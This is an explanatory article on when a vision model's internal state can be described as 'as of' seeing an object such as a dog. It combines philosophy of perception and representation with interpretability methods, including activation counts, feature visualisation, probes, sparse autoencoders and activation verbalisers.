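# When a vision model's internal state may be described as "as of" seeing an object

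## What it means to say a model's state is "as of" a dog

A vision model is a computer program, today nearly always an artificial neural network, that takes images as input and produces an output such as a category label, a caption, or an answer to a question. The network computes the output through many layers of intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. The internal state of some part of the network is the pattern of activations there while the network processes an image. Researchers routinely describe such states by what the images show. They write that a unit detects dogs, that a layer represents faces, or, in a phrase from the philosophy of perception, that the model is in a state "as of" seeing a dog. People apply this last description even when no dog is present, and they mean quite different things by it.

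In an invented example, an engineer has trained an image classifier, a model that assigns each photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, including "dog" and "fox". Unit D, late in the network, is a single number that the network computes afresh for every image. Its value is usually high for photographs of dogs and low for other photographs. When the engineer gives the classifier a photograph of a fox, unit D goes high and the classifier outputs "dog".

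If there was no dog, it would be false to say that the model saw one, because nobody can see a dog that isn't there, just as nobody can know a falsehood. Ordinary usage varies somewhat, since some people will say that Macbeth sees a dagger, but philosophers of perception mostly reserve "see" for cases where the object is there. It might still be true that the model was in a state as of a dog, because that description concerns how the state presents things and leaves open whether a dog is there.

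Philosophers use the phrase to cover both successful and unsuccessful perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) opens with the example of someone who has a visual experience as of a red object. That person may be seeing a red object, a green one that looks red, or nothing at all. The usual names for these cases, defined in the same encyclopedia's *The Problem of Perception* (2005), are veridical perception (the object appears as it is), illusion (the person perceives an object but it appears other than it is) and hallucination (the person perceives no such object, though the experience seems exactly like perceiving one). The fox photograph is closest to illusion, because there is an animal in the picture for the state to be wrong about. If the engineer forced unit D high while the classifier processed a picture of an empty field, the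 case would be closer to hallucination.

Grouping the three cases under one phrase does not commit anyone to the view that they are fundamentally alike, which disjunctivists deny. Many disjunctivists hold that when a person sees a tree, the tree itself is part of the experience, so no hallucination could be an event of the same fundamental kind. J. M. Hinton, an early disjunctivist, took a statement about how things appear to mean that the person is either perceiving something or having an illusion or hallucination of it. On his reading, the statement does not describe an inner event that the cases share. Part of this dispute is easier to settle for a network than for people, because the engineer can read off unit D's values for a dog and for a fox and may find that they are equal. A disjunctivist could accept that the two cases then share an activation and still deny that they share an experience.

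Barkasi and Openshaw, in *Perceiving objects the brain does not represent*, apply "as of" to signals in the brain as well as to experiences. They distinguish a natural sign, which indicates a thing only by depending on it, as smoke indicates fire, from a detachable stand-in, which still stands for the thing when it is absent. Their example is a group of neurons that respond to faces. If the neurons fire when no face is present, the firing has content as of a face only if it is a stand-in, because a natural sign does not signal a face that isn't there. The distinction fits unit D closely, and by the same reasoning, "unit D is in a state as of a dog" claims more than "unit D tends to go high when there are dogs".

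### Content, accuracy conditions and vehicles

Philosophers call the aboutness of mental states intentionality, and they call what such a state represents its intentional content, or content for short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, from the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey. "As of" descriptions concern content in the newspaper sense. The state of unit D in the classifier may represent a dog, but the unit does not contain a dog or a picture of one.

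A common way to make this exact is to define a state's content by its accuracy conditions, the conditions under which the state would be accurate. If a high value in unit D means that there is a dog in the picture, then it is accurate for a photograph of a dog and inaccurate for the fox. If it means only that there is a furry animal with a pointed muzzle, then the same activation is accurate for the fox, and the classifier's mistake happens at a later stage. So we have to know what unit D represents before we can judge whether its activation is inaccurate, and there are several competing theories of what determines that.

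The fact that unit D can mislead someone does not show that it has accuracy conditions. In the encyclopedia entry's counterexample, a car in the driveway may mislead someone into thinking that a neighbour is home, yet a parked car is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Similarly, if an engineer watches unit D and wrongly concludes that the photograph shows a dog, this does not prove that unit D misrepresented anything. The claim that human experiences have accuracy conditions has further support because people have fairly firm intuitions that, for instance, an experience in which a red fish looks blue is inaccurate. Nobody's intuitions about unit D deserve the same trust, so support for the claim that it has accuracy conditions has to come from facts about the network, such as what the unit does there.

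Some philosophers reject the claim even for human beings. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, held that the sensory part of an experience is a raw feel that does not represent how the world is, and that only the accompanying judgement can be right or wrong. The contemporary philosopher Charles Travis holds that experience presents a person with her surroundings, and that she can be accurate or inaccurate only when she takes them to be a certain way. On a view like Travis's, the classifier's error would be in the label "dog" and not in unit D.

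Having content that involves a dog is also not quite enough for a state to be "as of" a dog. A desire for a dog has such content, but it isn't inaccurate when no dog turns up. Someone who says that unit D's state is as of a dog, and means that the state was wrong because the animal was a fox, is treating the state as more like a belief than a desire.

A vehicle is the thing that carries a content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory they stand for is the content. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, often use the word "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers of 2020 and 2022. In one place a "feature" is a part of the network, such as a curve detector, and a few pages away it is a part of the world, such as a dog's head. *Mechanistic Interpretability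 Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word covers two lines of research, one into which contents a model has come to represent and the other into which of its parts represent them.

The vehicle may be a single unit or a combination of units. Researchers have found units that respond to several unrelated properties of the input. According to Williams and colleagues, this led to the hypothesis that networks encode features as directions. If a layer has *n* units, its state is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted mixture of the units. When *n* is large, the space has room for far more than *n* directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so a layer could encode more features than it has units. Unit D is a single unit for simplicity, but everything said about it below would apply equally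 to a direction.

### From pixels to activations to outputs

A digital photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. In a convolutional classifier, the older of the two main designs, each unit in the first layer covers a small square of the grid. It multiplies every number *x* in the square by a weight *w*, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and replaces a negative result with zero:

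*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The network applies the same weights at every position, so each set of weights yields a map of where some small pattern occurs, for example an edge at a certain slant. The next layer performs the same kind of operation on these maps, and so on upward. Units in later layers depend on larger regions of the image and tend to respond to more complex patterns. The last layer computes one score *s* for each category, and a standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

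*p*(dog) = exp(*s*_dog) / Σ exp(*s*_k), with the sum running over all categories *k*

The output is the category with the largest value.

Engineers start with random weights, run labelled photographs through the network, measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this many times. They attach the word "dog" to one of the output scores, but no word to unit D. Unit D came to respond as it does because weights that make it respond that way helped reduce the error, or arose alongside weights that did. The name "dog unit" is a hypothesis that a researcher adds afterwards.

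A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a vector, to which it adds a code for the patch's position. In each layer, a step called attention computes how much each patch should be influenced by every other patch, then adds a mixture of information from the others to its vector in those proportions. The layer then passes each vector separately through a small network. In a common version, the model also carries one extra vector that belongs to no patch, and the final layer computes the category scores from that vector. Patches from opposite corners of the picture can affect one another from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network combines information from opposite corners only in later layers.

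A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It typically consists of an image encoder, often a vision transformer, a language model, and weights between them that convert the encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors and the user's question, and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The system picks one, appends it and repeats. The model therefore does much more computation after the encoder has finished before it produces the sentence "There is a dog in the picture". That sentence can be wrong even if the encoder's state was correct, or right by luck when the question itself made "dog" a likely word.

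### Six claims in one description

Someone who says that unit D's state is as of a dog may be making one or more of the claims below. They are listed from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it says about unit D | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Its value depends statistically on whether the picture shows a dog | Measurements of the unit over many pictures with and without dogs |
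| Usable format | Later stages could extract that information by simple means | A simple decoder that succeeds on the network's activations |
| Use | Later stages do rely on it, and it makes a difference to the output | Interventions: changing the unit and watching what the network then does |
| Error | The state can be wrong about dogs, and was wrong about the fox | Grounds for assigning it the content "dog" over some broader content |
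| Likeness | The state resembles a perceptual experience in its structure or role | Comparison with the marks of perception in humans and animals |
| Consciousness | There is something it is like to be in the state | A defensible theory of consciousness, applied to the network |

The claims about information, format and use follow *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), in which philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists set out to sort the ways their fields use the word "representation". They distinguish four aspects: a state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. They build three levels from these aspects.

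At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. Unit D qualifies if the spread of its values over dog pictures differs from the spread over other pictures. The standard is very lax. A person's heart rate represents excitement by this measure, and any function of the image that is not constant represents the image. There is also a mathematical limit on what the information claim can establish. Write *I*(*X*; *Y*) for the mutual information between *X* and *Y*, a measure of how much one learns about *X* from *Y*. Since the network computes every layer from the pixels,

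*I*(dog; layer) ≤ *I*(dog; pixels)

for every layer. Processing can preserve information about dogs or lose it, and it can never add any. Judged by information alone, the raw photograph represents dogs at least as well as unit D does.

At Level 2, a state counts as a representation if it carries information that is useful for the system's goals, in a format from which some later stage could plausibly extract it. In the standard example, signals leaving the retina contain information about which objects are in view, but extracting it takes elaborate further processing. Later in the visual system, a linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of the activity with a threshold, is enough. The amount of usable information can therefore rise from layer to layer while the total falls, which explains why the layers are useful. Baker and colleagues stress that usability depends on the decoder, just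 as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key. Usefulness depends on the task, so the texture of a maze's walls is useless information to a rat until the task includes climbing out.

Level 3 requires that the system actually use the information its state carries. When a person judges which way a field of moving dots drifts overall, their neural activity carries information about many individual dots and clusters. All of this activity meets Level 2 because it is potentially useful, but perhaps only some of it affects the judgement, and only that part would count at Level 3. Similarly, Unit D in a classifier might track dogs accurately without influencing the label.

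Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels by merit, and they do not think that a higher level always contains the lower ones. In their example, biologists have known for decades that activity in the frog's optic tectum, a part of its brain, responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether its content is more like "frog food" or "small moving object". Its format is unsettled too. So evidence of use can be strong while the questions of format and content stay open. The table orders the levels by commitment, and establishing a later row may still leave an earlier one unsettled.

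The interpretation of the fox case depends on the level. At Level 1 there is no error. If unit D goes high for dogs and for certain foxes, it carries information about dogs-or-such-foxes, and it performed as usual. At Level 2 a high value for a fox is an error if the task is to pick out dogs, but the researcher chose that task. At Level 3 the researcher starts from an actual mistake, here the wrong label, and looks for the state that had the effect a dog would have had. This is a firmer basis because it rests on what happened inside the network. It also allows for another possible explanation, which Baker and colleagues call misuse, where the fault lies in how the network used the state. The late layers might contain everything needed to tell this fox from a dog, and the final step might fail to use it.

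None of the three levels covers the last two rows of the table. Baker and colleagues point to blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they report not seeing. These patients' visual representations can guide behaviour but are usually understood not to be conscious. Unit D could therefore pass every test of information, format and use without anyone having a reason to call its state an experience.

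People may also experience more than their visual systems represent. Barkasi and Openshaw describe someone looking at eight to ten pens, pencils and other items jumbled on a desk. The person seems to experience all of the items, yet experiments in which people follow several moving targets suggest that the visual system can track only four or five objects at a time. Barkasi and Openshaw conclude that people can experience objects which their visual systems do not represent. A critic could reject their premise that representing an object requires being able to track it through change. If the argument succeeds, though, neither the presence nor the absence of a representation reliably shows whether a system experiences an object.

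Some philosophers would object to the order of the table, which lists error and consciousness separately. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), aboutness comes from consciousness. In the strong version, every state that is about anything is constituted by conscious states, so unit D could not be wrong about dogs unless its state were conscious, and the table could not separate the two rows. The moderate version, which has more adherents, allows unconscious states to have content if they derive it at least partly from conscious ones. In one such proposal, the conscious states belong to a possible ideal interpreter, which might let unit D have content without having any experience. The table follows the rival tracking theories, which ground content in causal, informational or historical links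 to the environment. Their defenders treat whether unit D can be wrong about dogs as a separate question from whether it is conscious.

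## Showing that the state carries information about the object

The weakest claim in the table is that unit D's value depends on whether the picture shows a dog. A classifier has thousands of units, so before testing this claim, the engineer needs a reason to look at unit D in particular. The usual first step is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record one unit's value for each, and look at the photographs that gave the highest values. If nearly all of them show dogs, that unit is a candidate for the test.

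Such a page shows only the photographs that activate the unit most, so it can mislead the engineer about what the unit does at lower values. It can also mislead the engineer about the cause, because the unit's value is a single number that doesn't identify which part of the photograph produced it. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a unit labelled 3b:379 in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, but their evidence indicates that it responds to the clocks' curves. The units in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* often activate at the boundaries of objects, but they aren't boundary detectors, because they also activate where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one and no object ends. A unit that seems to respond to dogs may likewise be responding to grass, leads or sofas in the photographs.

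### Counting when unit D fires

A count over the whole range of pictures is better evidence than a page of favourites. Suppose the engineer takes 10,000 new photographs that played no part in the choice of unit D, and sets a threshold above which the unit counts as firing. These numbers are invented:

| Photographs | Number | Unit D fires | Unit D does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
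| Foxes | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Neither | 8,900 | 89 | 8,811 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,049 | 8,951 |

Recall is the share of dog pictures for which the unit fires. Precision is the share of its firings that come from dog pictures.

recall = 900 / 1,000 = 0.90

precision = 900 / 1,049 ≈ 0.86

A higher threshold would usually raise the precision and lower the recall. Mutual information combines all the counts in one figure. Let *x* stand for whether the picture shows a dog and *y* for whether the unit fires:

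*I*(dog; D) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

The sum has four terms, for dog and firing, dog and not firing, no dog and firing, and no dog and not firing. They come to 0.279 − 0.032 − 0.040 + 0.120, or about 0.33 bits. The most that any unit could achieve on this collection is the uncertainty of someone who knows only that one picture in ten shows a dog:

*H*(dog) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

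So learning whether unit D fires removes about 70 per cent of the uncertainty. This amply supports the claim that the state carries information about the object, at least for pictures like these.

Precision depends on the collection as well as on the unit. Unit D fires for 60 per cent of foxes and for 1 per cent of the pictures with neither animal. If the collection had contained 1,000 foxes and 8,000 pictures with neither animal, the unit would have fired 1,580 times at the same rates, with a precision of 0.57. If the collection had contained no foxes, the precision would have been 0.91, and the engineer would not have learned that the unit also fires for foxes. The engineer also cannot tell from the counts whether "dog or fox" would be a better description than "dog".

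The figure of 0.33 bits also doesn't measure error, and Level 1 doesn't include a notion of error. A unit that fired for exactly the pictures where unit D doesn't fire would carry just as much information.

### Synthesising an image that excites the unit

In feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, the researcher makes a picture instead of searching for one. The method needs the trained network and a chosen unit, but no photographs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out the procedure. Write *f*(*x*) for the unit's activation on an image *x*. The program typically starts from random noise, computes how *f* would change if each pixel changed slightly, and moves all the pixels a small step *η* in the direction that raises it:

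*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*

After many repetitions, the result is an image that activates the unit strongly, though not necessarily the one that would activate it most. For unit D, the image might be a jumble of snouts, fur and floppy ears.

Synthesising an image to activate a unit appeals to researchers because it seems to separate causes from correlations. A photograph of a dog has grass in it because the dog was standing on grass, whereas everything in the synthesised image is there because it made the unit more active. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) therefore hold in *Zoom In* that the method establishes a causal link. That link is from the picture to the unit, so the method does not show how the unit affects the label.

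The images are often hard to read. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) observes that current methods tend to produce unrecognisable pictures full of repeated patterns, and offers a method based on matching distributions that gives more understandable ones. But a clear picture can still reveal nothing about how the unit treats photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1, including a detector that tells photographs from synthesised images. A new unit in the circuit copied an existing feather unit when the input was a photograph, and an existing doughnut unit when it was a synthesised image. Anyone who visualised this new feather unit would therefore see a doughnut. The same technique could scramble the visualisations of the entire last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1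 to 68.7 per cent.

A second experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is more worrying because it used the unaltered InceptionV1, and nobody is likely to have tampered with the engineer's classifier. They synthesised images for the units of the last layer, each of which stands for a known category, and ran them through the network. If a synthesised cat shows what the network responds to in real cats, the two should produce similar activations throughout the network. But in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthesised cat and a photographed cat were about as dissimilar as those for a photographed cat and a photographed pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

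Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the method. Even if it perfectly identified the images that activate a unit most and least, and gave both activation values, no way of interpreting this result could guarantee, for neural networks in general, a better prediction for a new picture than guessing the midpoint. Two units could be activated most by the same image and still respond differently to every picture of a fox. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so visualisations may well be informative about the networks that people actually train, but showing that they are takes other evidence. The researchers advise using visualisations to explore and not to confirm, and always together with other methods.

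### The case for curve detectors

The fullest early attempt to justify a claim of the form "this unit detects such-and-such" concerns a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues argued that each of them detects curves at a particular slant, and gave seven lines of evidence:

1. They synthesised images to excite the units and reliably got curves.
2. They looked through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Images that excited a unit strongly had curves at the expected slant, and images that excited it moderately tended to have imperfect or tilted ones.
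3. They drew artificial curves with many slants, curvatures and backgrounds. The units fired only near the expected slant and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. They rotated photographs that excited one unit. It gradually stopped firing, and the unit for the next slant began.
5. They read a procedure for detecting curves off the weights leading into the units, although there were many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.
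6. They followed the outgoing connections and found that the later units drawing on the curve units respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. They set weights by hand to carry out the procedure, and the handmade units behaved much like the originals.

The combined evidence is stronger than any one part of it. Geirhos and colleagues' results weaken the evidence from synthesised images, but not the evidence from the drawn curves or the handmade weights. Their experiment on the unaltered network tested the last layer, not these early units. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later described the reconstruction from the weights in full in *Curve Circuits*.

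*Curve Detectors* also separates three claims that people conflate when they call a unit a detector. The first is that curves, rather than something correlated with curves, cause the unit to fire. The second is that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third is that it has no important second function. The paper adds a fourth claim about the whole family of units, which is that together they cover every orientation. Evidence for one of these claims may give little support to another, since a unit that fires for all sorts of curves might also fire for something else.

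The hardest question was whether the unit had a second function. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how active unit 3b:379 was for each. When the unit fired strongly, the image nearly always had a curve. But strong firing is rare, and most of the images he classed as curves came from the range where the unit fired weakly or not at all. He and his colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, so they did not report precision and recall. Instead, they weighted images by their contribution to the unit's average activation, and by that measure curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent.

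Cammarata and his colleagues examined which earlier units had driven the response to the unexplained images, and in many of these images they found faint curves that the hand labels had missed. They may be right about the curves, since Cammarata reports that after hundreds of images he could no longer tell faint curves from afterimages. But using the unit's own inputs to overrule a human label is somewhat circular in a test of what the unit detects. The artificial drawings help because the researchers knew exactly what was in them. Some simple drawings pushed the unit's response as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, but barely visible changes in slant or curvature could also shift it by several standard deviations.

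InceptionV1 has a unit much like unit D. Based on a synthesised image and a set of photographs, Olah and colleagues describe it as a detector for dog heads seen from any angle, and they suggest testing it further with rendered 3D models of dog heads. Researchers cannot draw every possible dog the way they can draw every curve within a range of orientations and sizes. Another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so an engineer who had looked only at its responses to cats would have wrongly taken it for a cat detector. Even for the curve units, Olah and colleagues do not entirely rule out a rare second trigger.

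### Probes and their controls

Sometimes the engineer suspects that a layer carries information about dogs but does not know where in the layer to look. The engineer can then train a linear decoder, called a linear probe, on the layer's activations for many labelled photographs. Training changes only the probe's weights, one per unit, and not the network. These weights define a direction in the layer's space, so the probe can succeed where no single unit would. The engineer measures the probe's accuracy on new photographs and compares it with a baseline. In the invented collection, a probe that always answered "no dog" would be right 90 per cent of the time.

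A probe can also be misleading because it is itself a trained model. If the layer preserves most of what was in the image, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any task from it, and its success then tells the engineer little about the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this, using probes that read the part of speech of each word from ELMo, a language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined

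selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was marginally more accurate on the real task, but it did nearly as well on the control's meaningless labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

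Photographs do not recur as words do, so a control for dogs has to take another form. One that could be adapted comes from a study of language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict from a model's internal state whether a later test on that state will succeed. States from early positions in the text succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. In the dog example, the engineer would control for background instead of position, by shuffling the dog labels among the photographs taken on grass, and separately among those taken indoors. A probe that relied only on the grass would then do about as well on the shuffled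 labels as on the real ones.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task's random labels must come from the probe alone. The method it introduced scored 74.48 per cent on the part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that made it the least selective method in the comparison, though other tests had indicated the opposite. If success on random labels came from the probe alone, the probe should be able to learn them from any representation. A layer that keeps the identity of each word makes random labels for words easier to learn, and in that case part of the control score is due to the layer.

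*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes the property being probed. For dogs, that conclusion would be too strong if the control used purely random labels. Such a control detects memorising, but a probe that relied on grass could still be both accurate and selective, because the link between grass and dogs is a real regularity in the images. High accuracy and selectivity also do not show whether the network uses the direction that the probe found.

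### Sparse features and the random-network baseline

A probe finds only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes a layer's activations for a very large number of inputs and learns a long list of directions *d*, usually many more than the layer has units, so that it can approximate each activation vector *a* by adding up just a few of them:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … , with nearly all the strengths *f* equal to zero

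Training reduces the squared distance between *a* and the sum, and either penalises non-zero strengths or allows only a fixed number of them. The output is a list of directions, called sparse features, and the few that are active for each image. One feature might be active mainly for images of dogs.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training does not take into account whether a person can make sense of the directions. Someone has to name them afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. The engineer therefore has to interpret a page of top images again, and faces the same problem as with the clocks.

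Several groups have applied the method to vision models. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders from language models to interpret three image encoders. Across the layers, an average image activated about five different features with CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, and about eight or nine with I-JEPA and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. In *TEVI*, Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026) broke CLIP's representation of an image into sparse features and trained a second module to keep only those that fit a given caption. In a controlled test with artificial captions, this preserved the attributes that the caption mentioned and discarded others. The result suggests that some sparse features correspond to distinctions that people would recognise, which a count of active features cannot show.

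A feature with a convincing name may still reflect little of what the network learned. Researchers often score features automatically. One language model writes a description of a feature from examples that activate it, and the score measures how well a model given that description can tell where the feature is active in new examples. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where the model received fresh noise in place of every word, which left nothing consistent to describe.

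The scores did not capture some differences between trained and random models. The features of random models tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those of trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. For the smallest models, the scores did separate trained from random. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already in its input. If so, the sparse features describe real structure that does not come from training.

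Their experiments were on text, and the result for images might differ, but the same precaution is easy to take with images. The engineer can build a copy of the classifier with random weights, search it for its best dog unit in the same way, and count how often that unit fires on the same 10,000 photographs. If that unit also reached 0.3 bits, unit D's figure would reflect how easily dogs stand out in these photographs, and there would be no reason to credit it to training.

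### Descriptions in words

A further method does away with the separate step of naming. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Their system consists of two modified copies of the model under study. A verbaliser receives one activation vector *h* and writes a few short passages about it. A reconstructor receives only those passages and produces a vector *ĥ*. Joint training makes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as small as possible, and success is the fraction of variance explained:

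FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of *h* from its mean)

A value of 1 would mean perfect recovery, and 0 would mean doing no better than always guessing the average vector. The systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training the verbaliser on summaries of the input written by another model, and penalised it for drifting far from that style. They also checked for a private code between the two copies. Shuffling a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the FVE seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. In tests where they knew some of what the activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, although the score on one classification test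 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent.

The descriptions also contain invented claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser might name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than details. A false statement should not help the reconstructor recover the vector, and deleting true statements did harm the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. However, the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

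Šekrst and Geld object to using reconstruction as the criterion. Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also confirm their main findings by other methods, including edits to the model's state, so the objection applies mainly to readers who treat a fluent description alone as an account of what the model represents.

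Some of the tasks used to evaluate earlier systems for putting activations into words may measure only how much of the input survives in the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that text recovered from the activations allowed competitive performance on those tasks. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it may answer from its own knowledge.

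*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) finds that the parts of vision-language models that read printed letters can help turn the vectors for other regions of an image into words. This works from the first layer of the language model, which suggests that the image encoder already supplies information in a form close to language. A fixed calculation picks the words from the model's own vocabulary, so there is less room for invented detail than when a second model writes the description.

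Suppose someone built a natural language autoencoder for the engineer's classifier and gave it the layer's activation for the fox photograph. The verbaliser writes "a dog on a lawn", and the reconstructor recovers the activation closely. This would show that, for this pair of models, those words correspond to activations very like that one. But "dog" might still mean "furry, with a pointed muzzle". The engineer could not rule this out by checking the description against the photograph, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked theirs against the input text. Because the photograph shows a fox, "dog" would count as an invention even if the state really was as of a dog.

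## Settling what the state represents, including when it is wrong

To say that unit D was wrong about the fox, the engineer has to know what a high value in the unit means. An obvious place to start is the counts from the invented collection. If a state represented whatever it correlates with best, "dog" would not be the winning description, because the unit also fired for most of the foxes:

| Proposed content | Precision | Recall | Mutual information |
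|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.33 bits |
| Dog or fox | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.35 bits |
| One of the 1,049 pictures for which the unit fires | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 bits |

If unit D represents "dog or fox", it was right about the fox. The bare list of 1,049 pictures fits the unit's responses perfectly because it is made from them. If that list determined what the unit represents, the unit could not be wrong about any picture in the collection.

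Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces to Jerry Fodor. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins explains how it arises for what Fodor called the crude causal theory, which holds that a mental symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. Things that aren't cats sometimes cause the symbol for cats, so the theory seems to imply that the symbol means "cat or one of those other things". Applying the symbol to one of those other things would then be correct, even though it appears to be a mistake.

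Baker and colleagues illustrate why there is no error at Level 1, where carrying information is enough for representation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the incoming image will at first reach left for things on the right. The states of this person's visual system carry as much information about location as before, because the flip is perfectly regular, even though it is natural to say that the system misrepresents where things are. Baker and colleagues also imagine a face-responsive brain area that responds to some face-like objects exactly as it does to faces. Judged by information alone, it correctly represents "face or face-like object".

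An engineer might reply that "dog" is the simpler description. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider a network that almost carries out a simple algorithm, and ask why a more complicated algorithm that exactly reproduces the network's mistakes would not describe it better. One of their answers is that simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction. This rules out the list, which predicts nothing about a new picture, but not "dog or fox", which is hardly more complicated than "dog" and predicts unit D's firing slightly better. The engineer needs another fact that makes one of the two the right content, and philosophers have proposed several.

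### Dretske: what the state learned to indicate

Fred Dretske first held that a state *N* indicates a condition *F* only if *P*(*F* | *N*) = 1, as Buckner (2022) explains in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*. For unit D, *P*(dog | firing) is 0.86, so by this standard the unit does not indicate dogs. To allow for error, Dretske separated learning from later use. If the correlation was perfect during learning, the state acquired *F* as its content then, and it can misrepresent when something else sets it off later.

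Buckner objects that learning is almost never like this. Animals make mistakes throughout training and go on improving for years afterwards. Unit D presumably made mistakes in training too, firing for some of the foxes in the classifier's training photographs. Even a perfect record during learning might not settle what a state represents. Lecture notes from the University of Houston give the example of a state that fired only for mice during learning and fires for a shrew afterwards. The shrew would have triggered it during learning too, if it had been there. So if content depends on what would cause the state, the state meant "mouse or shrew" from the start.

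Dretske's later view relies on function instead. A doorbell that rings because of a short circuit still means that someone is at the door, since that is what doorbells are for. Feser (2010) points out that we give the doorbell its function, whereas Dretske wanted functions that exist in nature, and looked for them in biological need and in learning. On Dretske's account, learning recruits a state to control behaviour because of what the state indicates, and the state then has the function of indicating it. Unit D's high value triggers the label "dog" today, but a different kind of cause, the unit's past correlation with dogs, explains why it is connected to that label. That correlation made the connection useful in training. The shrew objection loses its force, because a shrew that never appeared cannot explain why learning recruited the state.

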